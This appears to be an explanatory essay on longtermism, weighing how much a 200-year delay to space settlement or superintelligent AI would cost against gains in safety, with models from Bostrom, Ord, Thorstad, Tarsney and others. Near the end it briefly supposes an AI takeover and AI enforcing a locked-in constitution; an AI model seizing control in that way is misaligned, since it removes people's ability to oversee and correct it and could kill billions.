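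The estimate depends heavily on AGI, which he thinks will probably arrive this century and more likely than not cause explosive technological progress. Within years or decades, people would then develop many of the tools for making power permanent. A country with a small lead could become dominant, and its leaders would have a strong motive to secure their position against new weapons and new ideologies. If AGI comes much later, or changes the world slowly, much less would be settled by 2100.

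When he wrote, forecasts on the website Metaculus put the chance of AGI arriving at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He offers these figures only as a rough indicator, and they depend on how AGI is defined.

A claim about the next 200 years depends little on whether AGI arrives in 2045 or a few decades later, and much more on whether AGI would make anything permanent. Karnofsky considers what would remain of his case for a "most important century" if it didn't. He argues that this century would still be humanity's last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different, even if billions of years of unpredictable events followed. But unless some of that influence lasted, the century would be a turning point in history without deciding the long-run future.

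## How much would a delay of 200 years cost?

In absolute numbers, delaying space settlement by 200 years could prevent more lives than there have ever been. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a civilisation that could settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains about 10^13 stars. If an average star can support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. Each century of delay would then prevent about 10^23 lives, or more than 10 trillion every second. Two centuries of delay would prevent about two trillion times as many lives as there have been so far. If future people could exist as computer simulations, the loss would be 10^29 lives a second.

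These numbers seem to show that we should develop technology as fast as possible. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, because the same numbers make it far worse never to settle space at all. (Many people now use "astronomical waste" for that larger loss, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out, but Bostrom meant the cost of starting late.)

### Why does safety count for more than speed?

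Suppose a good future would end at a fixed date T years from now and would be equally valuable in every year until then. Let p be the chance that humanity achieves it. Waiting D years leaves only T − D good years, but suppose it also raises the chance of success by Δp. Waiting is then better if

(p + Δp)(T − D) > pT, which means Δp > pD/(T − D)

If T is a billion years and D is 200, the delay loses 0.00002 per cent of the future. Raising the chance of success by 0.00002 percentage points is enough to make up for that loss, and half that increase is enough if the chance was 50 per cent to begin with.

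Raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent is worth a delay of 10 million years, and raising it from 50 to 51 per cent is worth almost 20 million. This fits Bostrom's claim that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He reasons that galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades.

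The result doesn't depend much on every year being equally valuable. If civilisation spread in all directions at a steady speed, its volume would grow with the cube of time, and a late start would mean losing the last 200 years, when it would be largest. The loss would be four times as big, or 0.00008 per cent. On the other hand, the formula gives no value to the years of waiting, although billions of people would be living through them. And if a good civilisation would last a billion years whenever it began, none of those years would be lost by starting late. The length of the future matters much more. If humanity had only 10,000 years left, a delay of 200 years would lose 2 per cent of them.

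### How much does the expanding universe take away?

A late start also puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so even light leaving the Earth today will never reach the most distant galaxies. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that light leaving now could reach only the roughly 20 billion galaxies currently within 16.5 billion light years. This radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Because volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year.

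Each year of delay would lose about three galaxies, so a delay of 200 years would lose about 600. That is about one in 30 million of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, roughly a sixth of the share of time lost in the billion-year example. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, and a delay of a billion years about 20 per cent.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) therefore sees no need for "a grand strategy of haste". In the later paper, he argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of our spacecraft by one part in 5 billion. The same improvement in our chance of surviving until launch, or in what we did with each galaxy, would also be enough.

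In a very long future, a 200-year delay would lose a larger share of the galaxies than of the time. Ord expects the few dozen galaxies bound to ours by gravity to be cut off from all others in about 150 billion years, but anyone living there could still have trillions of years before the stars went out. Two centuries is one part in 5 billion of a trillion years, while the share of galaxies lost is still one in 30 million. These proportions are much the same for any spacecraft travelling at more than 2 per cent of the speed of light. They assume that the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, but Ord acknowledges that this isn't settled.

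### What could go wrong while people wait?

These losses are so small that almost anything else that changes during the wait will matter more. Suppose a new technology has a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation if people use it now, and 200 years of preparation would remove that danger. Suppose also that waiting adds a separate risk of 0.025 per cent a year, which comes to 4.9 per cent over 200 years (1 − 0.99975^200). The chance of survival is then 95.1 per cent with the wait and 95 per cent without it, so nearly all the benefit of waiting is lost. An added risk of one in 4,000 a year would be very hard to detect, because humanity could easily live with it for centuries without a disaster.

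Risk counts against waiting only if waiting adds to it. If using the technology would leave the yearly danger unchanged, people would face that danger whether they waited or not. Writers on existential risk therefore distinguish between state risks and transition risks. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, as the risk of nuclear war does while countries keep large arsenals. A transition risk comes from making a particular change, such as using a powerful technology for the first time. Waiting doesn't increase a transition risk, and may reduce it if people use the time to prepare. Fitch, interviewing Ord for the Los Angeles Review of Books, says state risks need a fast response and transition risks need careful management.

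Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs state risk against the risk of the transition itself to work out when people should start using superintelligent AI. In this model, they should wait as long as another year of preparation would raise the chance of a safe transition by a larger proportion than the year's state risk would lower the chance of reaching it.

Suppose the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year until a successful transition ends it. Suppose also that the transition risk starts at 20 per cent and that preparation reduces it by a fiftieth of its current value each year.

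| Length of wait | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance of a safe transition | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| 72 years | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| 200 years | 82% | 99.6% | 82% |
| 400 years | 67% | almost 100% | 67% |

The best wait is about 72 years, and waiting 200 years is hardly better than going ahead at once. But if the only state risk were the 1 in 10,000 per century that Ord estimates for natural disasters, the best wait would be about 410 years. So the case for a 200-year delay depends heavily on how much of today's risk is state risk. We can't work that out from Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, because it combines both kinds of risk.

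A delay can also change how good the future is. It might give people time to build better institutions, or give a dictator time to make his rule permanent. If the future is a billion years long, making it worse by one part in 5 million would lose as much value as a 200-year delay.

### Who pays for the delay?

Almost everyone now alive would die during a 200-year delay. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom discusses what this means for a "person-affecting" view, on which we have reason to improve people's lives but not to create more people. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would take perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote, a disaster on a scale similar to world poverty or disease. But if new technology might let people alive today live far longer, they would have a strong interest in getting it soon. Someone with this view therefore has to balance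 speed against safety, whereas someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should always choose safety.

Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. About 170,000 people die every day. He takes the average person to have 40 years left, and supposes that superintelligent AI could lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give people an average of 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone immediately, launching it now rather than never lengthens the average life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

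People might do better still by waiting a little. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is then about nine years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. People now alive could expect about 910 more years on average, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate. With a launch after 200 years, the risk would be almost zero, but people now alive could expect only 49 more years. Even 49 is too high, because the model uses a constant death rate, under which a few people live for another two centuries without the new medicine.

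In more detailed versions of the model, the best plan is often to develop the AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it fully, while researchers test the actual system. Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving them priority would usually shorten the best delay.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped found longtermism. Bostrom says explicitly that he left future generations out, and in a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he adds that the best date also depends on other important factors. Life-years may be the wrong measure even for people alive today. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper objects that ordinary people also want their children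 to be happy and the world not to end.

Adding up life-years also ignores how they are distributed. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. Under the formula, an AI that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then be acceptable as long as the rest lived for 1,400 years, though few people would agree.

The person-affecting view also has trouble with long delays. A decision to wait 200 years would change who met whom, and so who was born. Nobody born much later could be better off because of the decision, since they wouldn't have existed without it. But the same reasoning implies that burying waste that will poison people in 300 years wrongs none of them, if burying it also affects who is born. Most people find this hard to believe, which is a reason to give future people at least some weight.

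Giving future lives even a little weight could be decisive. If ten billion people were alive at any time for a billion years, they would live 10^19 years in total. Even if each of those years counted for only a thousandth as much as a year for someone alive now, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of that future would count for as much as 10^14 years for people alive now. This is about nine times what eight billion people would gain by living for 1,400 years each. However, by this reasoning we would follow the view with the biggest numbers even if we hardly believed it. This problem, known as fanaticism, also arises when we compare theories of value.

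### Does a benefit count for less because it is later?

A pure time discount gives the same happiness or suffering less weight merely because it comes later. At 1 per cent a year, a benefit 200 years away has only 14 per cent of the weight of the same benefit today (1/1.01^200). All future years together, however many there are, count for about as much as 100 years would without discounting. A 200-year delay then removes 86 per cent of the value of the future instead of 0.00002 per cent. The delay could be worthwhile only if it made a good future more than seven times as likely, which is impossible if the chance is already above 14 per cent.

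Bostrom says his conclusion would hold with discounting only if the rate were very low. At 0.0001 per cent a year, a delay of 200 years would reduce the future's value by 0.02 per cent, and a delay of 10 million years would reduce it by more than 99.99 per cent. The longest delay worth accepting to raise the chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent would fall from 10 million years to about 10,000.

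The usual reply is that when someone suffers doesn't affect how bad the suffering is. Someone in 1026 who applied a discount of 1 per cent a year would have counted one death that year as worse than 20,000 deaths in 2026. There are better reasons to discount later benefits, but they don't support a pure time discount. The benefits may never arrive, but p already includes the chance of extinction, so discounting for it would count it twice. Extra money may be worth less to richer descendants, but that is a reason to discount money rather than happiness. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject pure discounting, but adds that they may have to compromise if our actions could affect infinitely many people.

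Discounting can also make people more cautious about risking their own lives, because most of the 1,400 years they might gain are far in the future. In Bostrom's 2026 model, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year lowers the highest risk worth accepting for an immediate launch from 97 to about 44 per cent. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, a higher discount rate can make it better to launch sooner.

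### Should humanity stop to think first?

If so little is lost by waiting, humanity could spend a long time working out what is valuable before it makes choices it can't reverse, such as how to settle space. Supporters call this the long reflection. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years after reducing the risk of extinction to almost zero. He calls this "absolutely nothing" for a species that might last for billions of years. In *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) cites proposals for a reflection lasting anywhere from centuries to millions of years.

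On the assumptions used above, 10,000 years would cost 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future. Staying safe for that long is the harder problem. To keep the total added risk below 1 per cent, people would have to hold the yearly added risk below about one in a million, which is roughly Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone. EA Forum's *Long reflection* also reports a doubt about whether reducing risk and reflecting should be separate stages.

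The long reflection might itself put a permanent government in power. For 10,000 years, someone would have to stop every group on Earth from launching ships to other stars. MacAskill also suggests that laws might be needed to stop any country from becoming populous enough to conquer the rest. An authority strong enough to enforce all this would have much of the power needed to make its rule permanent, and it would have to give up that power when the reflection ended.

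Bostrom raises a similar worry about pauses in AI development. The means of enforcing a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism, and a short pause could turn into a permanent ban without anyone intending it. People often put off something frightening until tomorrow, then do the same the next day. If the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each generation may postpone the decision again. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement, but a single authority overseeing a long reflection would have no competitors.

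People's values might also drift while they reflected. Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, so nobody who began the project would be alive to judge the result. People might change their minds because they found better arguments, or because some bad ideas spread easily. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that groups that misunderstood the world have lost out in war and trade, and that without this pressure, ideas would spread because they were fun to believe or helped their followers to shame opponents. In an economy that had stopped growing, people could get richer only by making others poorer, and they would use moral arguments against each other.

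The evidence for this is thin. The essay mentions that Japan seems to have made no great advance while it was closed to the world, and that politically fashionable ideas are more entrenched in universities than in business. War also rewards useful falsehoods, and it tests beliefs about engineering better than beliefs about ethics. The essay argues in response that practical work trains people to think carefully about everything. It also acknowledges that MacAskill may not have intended the harsh version of the proposal it criticises, with little or no growth.

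Two other objections apply even if the economy keeps growing. *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether lack of time to think is humanity's main problem. If something else makes people reason badly, another 10,000 years might only make them more confident in their mistakes. A commenter on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* points out that many people become committed altruists because they see urgent problems. If humanity had already solved those problems, people might come to care about different things, though he doesn't claim this would be worse.

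The essay itself proposes that people reflect while the economy grows and they settle other galaxies. This would preserve competition and avoid the need for a worldwide ban. But if the first settlers could keep their star systems for ever, some of the most important choices would become irreversible before people had finished reflecting.

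## What does this imply for priorities about existential risk?

If a 200-year delay loses almost none of the future's value, people who care about the far future should care more about which permanent state humanity reaches than about when. Greaves and MacAskill argue that we can improve the far future without predicting much about it, even though most of us can't predict what our actions will lead to in 50 years, let alone in a million.

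They ask us to suppose four things. At least two persistent states differ a great deal in value, the world isn't in any of them yet, it might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and something we can do now would make it more likely to settle into a better one. The effects of our action then last as long as the state does. Someone who helps to prevent extinction doesn't need to know what people will believe or where they will live in a million years. She needs to know only that there would otherwise be no people, and that a future with people is better on average than one without. (Extinction fits this description loosely, since humanity already exists and the aim is to keep it that way.)

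### How does preventing extinction compare with saving lives now?

Greaves and MacAskill compare the cost-effectiveness of helping people today with that of reducing extinction risk. Insecticide-treated bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and they doubt that any well-tested way of helping people today does much better. To value work on extinction, they multiply the reduction in risk by the expected number of future lives. Their main estimate is 10^24 future lives, and their low estimate is 10^18. They also give a restricted estimate of 10^14, which applies if people never leave the Earth or create digital minds.

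They illustrate the calculation with asteroids. The chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining large asteroids would cost at most $1.2 billion and lower the risk of extinction by about 3 in a trillion. With 10^24 lives at stake, that comes to nearly 300,000 lives per $100.

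| Lives saved per $100 | Main estimate | Low estimate | Restricted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (present lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safe | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, only the work on AI beats bednets, and its figures have the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. They consider both numbers very cautious but admit that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They also say their argument depends on the problem being neglected, and when they wrote in 2021, the only large foundation focusing on it spent less than $30 million a year on it.

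If nothing on the list were worth funding today, a donor could pay for research into better options or invest the money for later. Money invested today can last until a decisive event 200 years away. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set up funds of £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to be paid out partly after 100 years and partly after 200. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million.

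### What if the risk stays high?

All these figures assume that if humanity avoids a disaster this century, the later lives will follow. But another disaster a century later might still prevent them. *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad's paper on the time of perils, works out how much difference this later risk makes, starting from a simple model by Ord.

In the model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, the risk of extinction is r in every century, and nothing has any value after extinction. The chance of surviving for i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

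v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If existential risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity's whole future is worth only four times as much as one century, compared with 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gains this century, worth v, and then has the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. These add up to v/r, so the expected gain is

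fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the cut is more likely to prevent extinction, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future. With r at 20 per cent and f at 10 per cent, this century's risk falls from 20 to 18 per cent and the gain is 0.1v, or ten years of human history. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only v.

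A cut of one percentage point is worth less if pessimists are right that the risk is high. The gain is 0.5v when the risk is 2 per cent a century and only 0.05v when it is 20 per cent. Comparing equal percentage-point cuts may seem fairer than comparing cuts by the same fraction, because halving a large risk is probably harder than halving a small one.

The argument also fails under more optimistic assumptions about the future. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as this one, cutting this century's 20 per cent risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut gains 4.5v. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century gains about 0.56v, and nobody knows how to do that.

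Still, 0.1v is a great deal. If the population is ten billion, a century contains a trillion years of human life, and a tenth of that is 100 billion years. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) estimates that the best health programmes in poor countries provide a year of healthy life for about $100. At that price, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 per cent would be worth $10 trillion.

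So attempts to reduce a high, constant risk can still be worth funding, but each has to compete on cost. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, with a constant risk of 20 per cent, $1 billion spent on AI safety would save about 50 million years of life, at $20 per year of life. Their figures for pandemics come to about $110,000 per year of life, over a thousand times the cost of the health programmes.

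### Why does a short period of danger matter so much?

Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth far more if the risk is 20 per cent per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.01 per cent. A civilisation that survives both centuries can then expect 9,999 more. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century from 80 to 82 per cent, and the chance of surviving both from 64 to 65.6 per cent. The gain is 1.6 per cent of 9,999v, or about 160v, which is 1,600 times the gain if the risk never falls.

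If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the later risk is s, the general formula is

gain = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the extra time humanity can expect to live during the dangerous period, and it is never more than fv. When the gain is large, nearly all of it comes from the second part, the higher chance of reaching safety. The table shows the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

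| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

(One sentence in the paper gives 160v for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but its own table and formula give 16v.)

The gain shrinks along each row because every extra dangerous century multiplies the chance of reaching safety by 0.8. *High risk, low reward* gives the analogy of a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, she should do all she can to survive. If it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

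200 years and 5,000 years are both very short on a geological timescale, but protecting humanity this century is worth 160v if the danger lasts 200 years and 0.1v if it lasts 5,000. So a longtermist who thinks the risk is high now needs good evidence that it will fall soon and by a large amount, and the evidence for such a time of perils is disputed.

### Could later events cancel what we do?

Tarsney asks a similar question but includes more ways an achievement could lose its effect. He compares two uses of $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on existential risk would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in this part of the universe 1,000 years from now.

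To estimate how small the increase would be, he supposes that if everyone alive worked on nothing else for 1,000 years, they could raise this chance by one percentage point. A million dollars would pay for about one 500-billionth of that work, so it would raise the chance by 2 in 100 trillion. He thinks this estimate is almost certainly far too low, but he wants to test whether longtermism holds up under unfavourable assumptions.

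After those 1,000 years, two kinds of event could mean that it no longer makes a difference whether the research succeeded. A new catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or aliens could have built a civilisation in its place. Tarsney calls these "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes that they happen at a constant average rate. The chance that none has happened after t years is then e^(−λt), where λ is the rate per year.

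In one of his two models, people never leave the solar system and civilisation always provides six billion years of healthy life per year. A 2-in-100-trillion chance of saving civilisation is then worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year the benefit lasts. To match the 10,000 years of healthy life that the health programmes provide, the benefit has to last 83 million years on average. The research is therefore better only if λ is below about 0.000000012 a year.

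That limit is very hard to meet. Tarsney suggests that another intelligent species might evolve on Earth often enough to exceed it without any other events. This would require an average wait of less than 83 million years, far shorter than the average of roughly 1.4 billion that even odds of a successor within a billion years imply. But new catastrophes could easily happen more often than once every 83 million years.

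In his other model, people start settling space in 1,000 years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The average star supports 300 million people. The number of stars people can reach grows with the cube of time, so later years count for much more. In this model, the research is the better choice if λ is below 0.000135 a year, or about one cancelling event every 7,400 years. If such an event happens only once in 100,000 years, the research does about 33,000 times as much good as the health programmes.

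A rate of 0.000135 a year is about 1.3 per cent a century. So if humanity eventually spreads through the galaxy, it doesn't have to become almost perfectly safe for the research to be worthwhile. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower, but that it could reasonably be higher.

The results also depend heavily on his cautious starting numbers. If $1 million could reduce the risk by one in ten billion, and civilisation in the solar system became 100 times as valuable as it is today, the research would be the better choice even if a cancelling event happened about every 170 years.

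### Does the case depend on tiny chances of huge payoffs?

Nobody knows the rate of cancelling events or whether people will settle space. If we want to maximise expected value, we should average over all the possibilities rather than use only the most likely numbers. The average favours longtermism because the best possibilities are so much better than the others.

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events will happen just once in a million years on average. If both are true, the research does about 47 million times as much good as the health programmes. The chance of both is one in a million, so this possibility alone means the research does about 47 times as much good as the programmes on average.

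Many people would find this a strange reason to give up 10,000 years of healthy life. The money has the hoped-for effect only if both assumptions are true and the research prevents extinction. The chance of that is about one in 50 million trillion. The problem of fanaticism, which came up in comparing theories of value, arises here even for someone who is certain that only total wellbeing matters.

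The chance that a $1 million donation succeeds is tiny partly because $1 million is a small share of what humanity could spend. A single vote also has a very small chance of deciding an election, but few people would call voting fanatical for that reason. If enough donors gave, their combined chance of success could rise towards one per cent, but their donations wouldn't make it more likely that space settlement is possible. The worry about fanaticism is therefore strongest where the case for giving relies on unlikely facts about the universe.

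The worry about relying on tiny probabilities is much weaker for someone with more optimistic estimates. If $1 million has a one-in-ten-million chance of preventing a catastrophe, and space settlement and a very stable civilisation are each more likely than not, the case for longtermism doesn't rest on such extreme odds. Tarsney therefore concludes that longtermism passes his test if we are willing to maximise expected value whatever the odds, but that on some reasonable views it passes only because of tiny probabilities.

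He also suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions. If a cancelling event happens about every 100,000 years, nearly all the benefit of preventing extinction comes within the next million years or two.

### What if we can't tell which actions help?

Tarsney assumes that the research is more likely to help than to do harm, but many actions could do either. Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, notes that the Roman destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, yet it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. When good and bad effects are about equally likely, they largely cancel in the expected value, which is one way for an action to wash out.

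An action can also have no lasting effect. Hiroshima and Nagasaki returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, economists found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the places hit hardest and those hit least. Historians and economists have found some effects that lasted longer, such as lower trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but these are rare and some are contested.

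This evidence concerns events that people survived, so it doesn't show that the effects of extinction would fade over time. Thorstad accepts that longtermism may have been right about the American survey of dangerous asteroids, which cost about $70 million. It was clear, without any theory of history, that a warning could help. In a talk on the same paper, he grants that longtermism probably also holds for a donor today who is willing to support any cause, but he argues that such cases are unusual.

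Schwitzgebel goes further in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, arguing that we can't justifiably believe that anything we could do now will have more than a negligible good effect a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that the universe may last forever, so that every action has infinitely many good and bad effects. Infinity minus infinity has no definite value, so even a 0.1 per cent chance of such a universe leaves the total undefined.

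This argument also applies to ordinary choices. It would leave us unable to compare giving $1 million to charity with using the money to burn down a neighbour's house. A longtermist can reply that we should ignore effects so remote that we know nothing about them. Schwitzgebel then asks why we shouldn't ignore effects a billion years away for the same reason.

To show how little we know about them, he gives arguments for conclusions he doesn't accept. Suppose a year in which the Earth has both people and other thriving species is worth X, and a year without people is worth X/100. Suppose also that humanity will almost certainly destroy itself within 10,000 years, in a disaster that leaves the planet worth only X/200 a year. The Earth would then be worth about 5 million X over a billion years. If people peacefully stopped having children now, it would be worth 10 million X, because dolphins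 and other animals would do better.

A longtermist can object that humanity might not destroy itself. With these numbers, even a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving for a billion years would make it better for humanity to continue. Schwitzgebel answers that if people disappeared, a gentler species might evolve, with lives as good as ours and a better chance of lasting that long. The dispute then depends on whether humanity is more likely to survive that long than such a species is to evolve and do so, and we have very little evidence about that.

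Schwitzgebel's other example is a nuclear war with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. Suppose the survivors become more careful, so that the risk of extinction falls from 2 to 1.9 per cent a century for the next 10,000 years. Even counting the risk from the war itself, humanity's chance of lasting that long rises from 13.3 to 14 per cent, so the war seems to help. He thinks it is too easy to invent such stories and attach numbers to them, and he isn't recommending a war.

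This defeats longtermism only if the good and bad possibilities balance almost exactly. If preventing a war had a 50.1 per cent chance of saving a trillion lives and a 49.9 per cent chance of losing a trillion, it would save two billion lives on average. Schwitzgebel recognises this, and says we aren't entitled to favour either direction even that slightly.

Greaves and MacAskill disagree. They accept that the unpredictable effects of a shopping trip cancel out, but they think it would be too pessimistic to say that AI safety research is no more likely to make AI safer than to make it more dangerous. They also acknowledge that a person in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because he had no idea how valuable science would be. They reply that it is still rational to act on our best estimates, even though we know we have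 probably missed something important.

This reply explains why the medieval believer wasn't irrational, but it doesn't show that he did any good, and our own best estimates might be no better than his. The claim that finding asteroids reduces the danger of an impact seems much safer to trust than the claim that a particular moral idea will benefit people in a million years.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion also covers only effects at least a billion years away, and he supports work to improve the next several hundred years. He and Tarsney might often fund the same things, since most of the benefit in Tarsney's example comes long before a billion years. But Schwitzgebel's reasons for doubt also apply to some earlier effects, and he doesn't say exactly when we become too ignorant to act.

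### What if only extinction lasts?

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people who think the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade should simply protect the survival of human-originating civilisation. They would still work to prevent pandemics or nuclear wars that could kill everyone, but would have less reason to campaign for better institutions, except where these made extinction less likely or helped people soon.

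People who believe that only extinction has lasting effects would also have little long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover, since a civilisation of AI systems would still count as human-originating. They could object that the AI civilisation would be much worse than ours, but that would matter for the far future only if its bad values lasted, and then extinction would not be the only outcome with lasting effects. They could still want to stop the takeover because it would kill eight billion people.

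The main reply in *Beyond Existential Risk* is that lock-in lasts too. AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first owners of distant star systems might be able to defend them forever. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, but offer no model to support this.

If humanity's long-run future does get locked in, a change that would normally fade could become permanent, provided it survives until then. Suppose a reform has a 1 per cent chance of being reversed each year. It has an 82 per cent chance of surviving until a lock-in 20 years away, but only a 13 per cent chance if the lock-in is 200 years away. So 200 years is a long time for a law or a moral campaign, even though it is short in geological time. Tarsney suspects that work on existential risk may do more good than work on values and institutions, because later generations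 can more easily undo a reform or achieve it without our help.

A reform also has to affect what is locked in. For example, a law on how people may treat digital minds could shape a permanent constitution, but a change to parking fines would not, even if it lasted until the constitution took effect.

### What should people do about lock-in?

*Beyond Existential Risk* suggests postponing irreversible decisions where possible. Governments could agree to slow the development of AGI by regulating it or limiting the computing power companies may use. They could make treaties on digital rights or space resources expire unless later governments renew them. And they could temporarily ban settling or claiming territory in space.

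The other approach is to improve the decisions people do make. MacAskill and Assadi would like power over AGI spread widely enough that no single country or company dominates. They want people to discuss and explore moral questions before anything becomes permanent, perhaps with help from AI. They also want the people who design lasting institutions to be responsible and humble, not ideologues or would-be dictators.

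These aims can conflict. If careful countries postpone AGI and a reckless one doesn't, the delay could leave the decision to the worst people. A strict worldwide ban might prevent this but, like a long reflection, it risks permanent rule.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that people who care equally about all times should work on "grand challenges". An event is a grand challenge if decisions around it could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. Eliminating a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction would qualify. So would a space treaty with a 1 per cent chance of settling who owns the galaxy, if a good version would make the future 10 per cent better than a bad one (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001).

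This would add issues such as the rights of digital beings and the government of space to the usual list of existential risks. But the threshold measures only how much depends on a decision, and a donor also needs to know how much she can change it. If the treaty is worth 0.1 per cent of the future's value and her work has a one-in-a-million chance of improving it, her work is worth one billionth of the future's value. It is also hard to tell whether an issue passes the threshold, because nobody can estimate the value of the future to within 0.1 per cent, and doubling the guess about the treaty would double the result.

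Extending the list of permanent outcomes beyond extinction makes longtermism acceptable to more people. Those who see no value in creating extra happy people may not think extinction is bad for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill point out that they can still care how a powerful AI would treat whoever exists, because a large population would exist in those futures either way. Similarly, people who expect the future to be bad on average would have no reason to prolong it for its own sake, but they would have good reason to make it less terrible.

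### What if present needs come first?

Some people reject longtermism because they think we owe more to people who are alive now. For some of them, the size of the future and our chances of improving it make no difference. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson examines whether we can reject longtermism on such moral grounds alone, and warns that the arguments for this may also support conclusions we should reject. The extreme version of the view implies that we should buy bednets even if the same money were certain to save a billion people in 500 years. A more moderate version gives extra weight to people alive now but lets a large enough benefit to the future outweigh it.

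Existential risk matters even if we put the present first, because a disaster this century would kill people who are alive today. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If that catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the money saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for $4,000, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the AI figures. Preventing extinction by pandemic would cost almost $70 million per life saved, though this leaves out the smaller epidemics that better health care would also prevent.

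| If you think that… | and that… | then the priority is… |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of extinction is high now | it will fall very low within a few centuries | Getting humanity through the dangerous period |
| The risk of extinction is high now | it will stay high | Whichever work saves the most life for its cost, including health care and the cheapest ways of reducing risk |
| Humanity may settle space and last for millions of years | we should maximise expected value however small the chances | Reducing existential risk, even with a very small chance of success |
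| Humanity may settle space and last for millions of years | tiny chances of vast payoffs shouldn't decide what we do | Reducing existential risk only where there is a reasonable chance of success, and otherwise helping people sooner |
| Extinction lasts | everything else fades | Preventing the end of civilisation, with little long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover |
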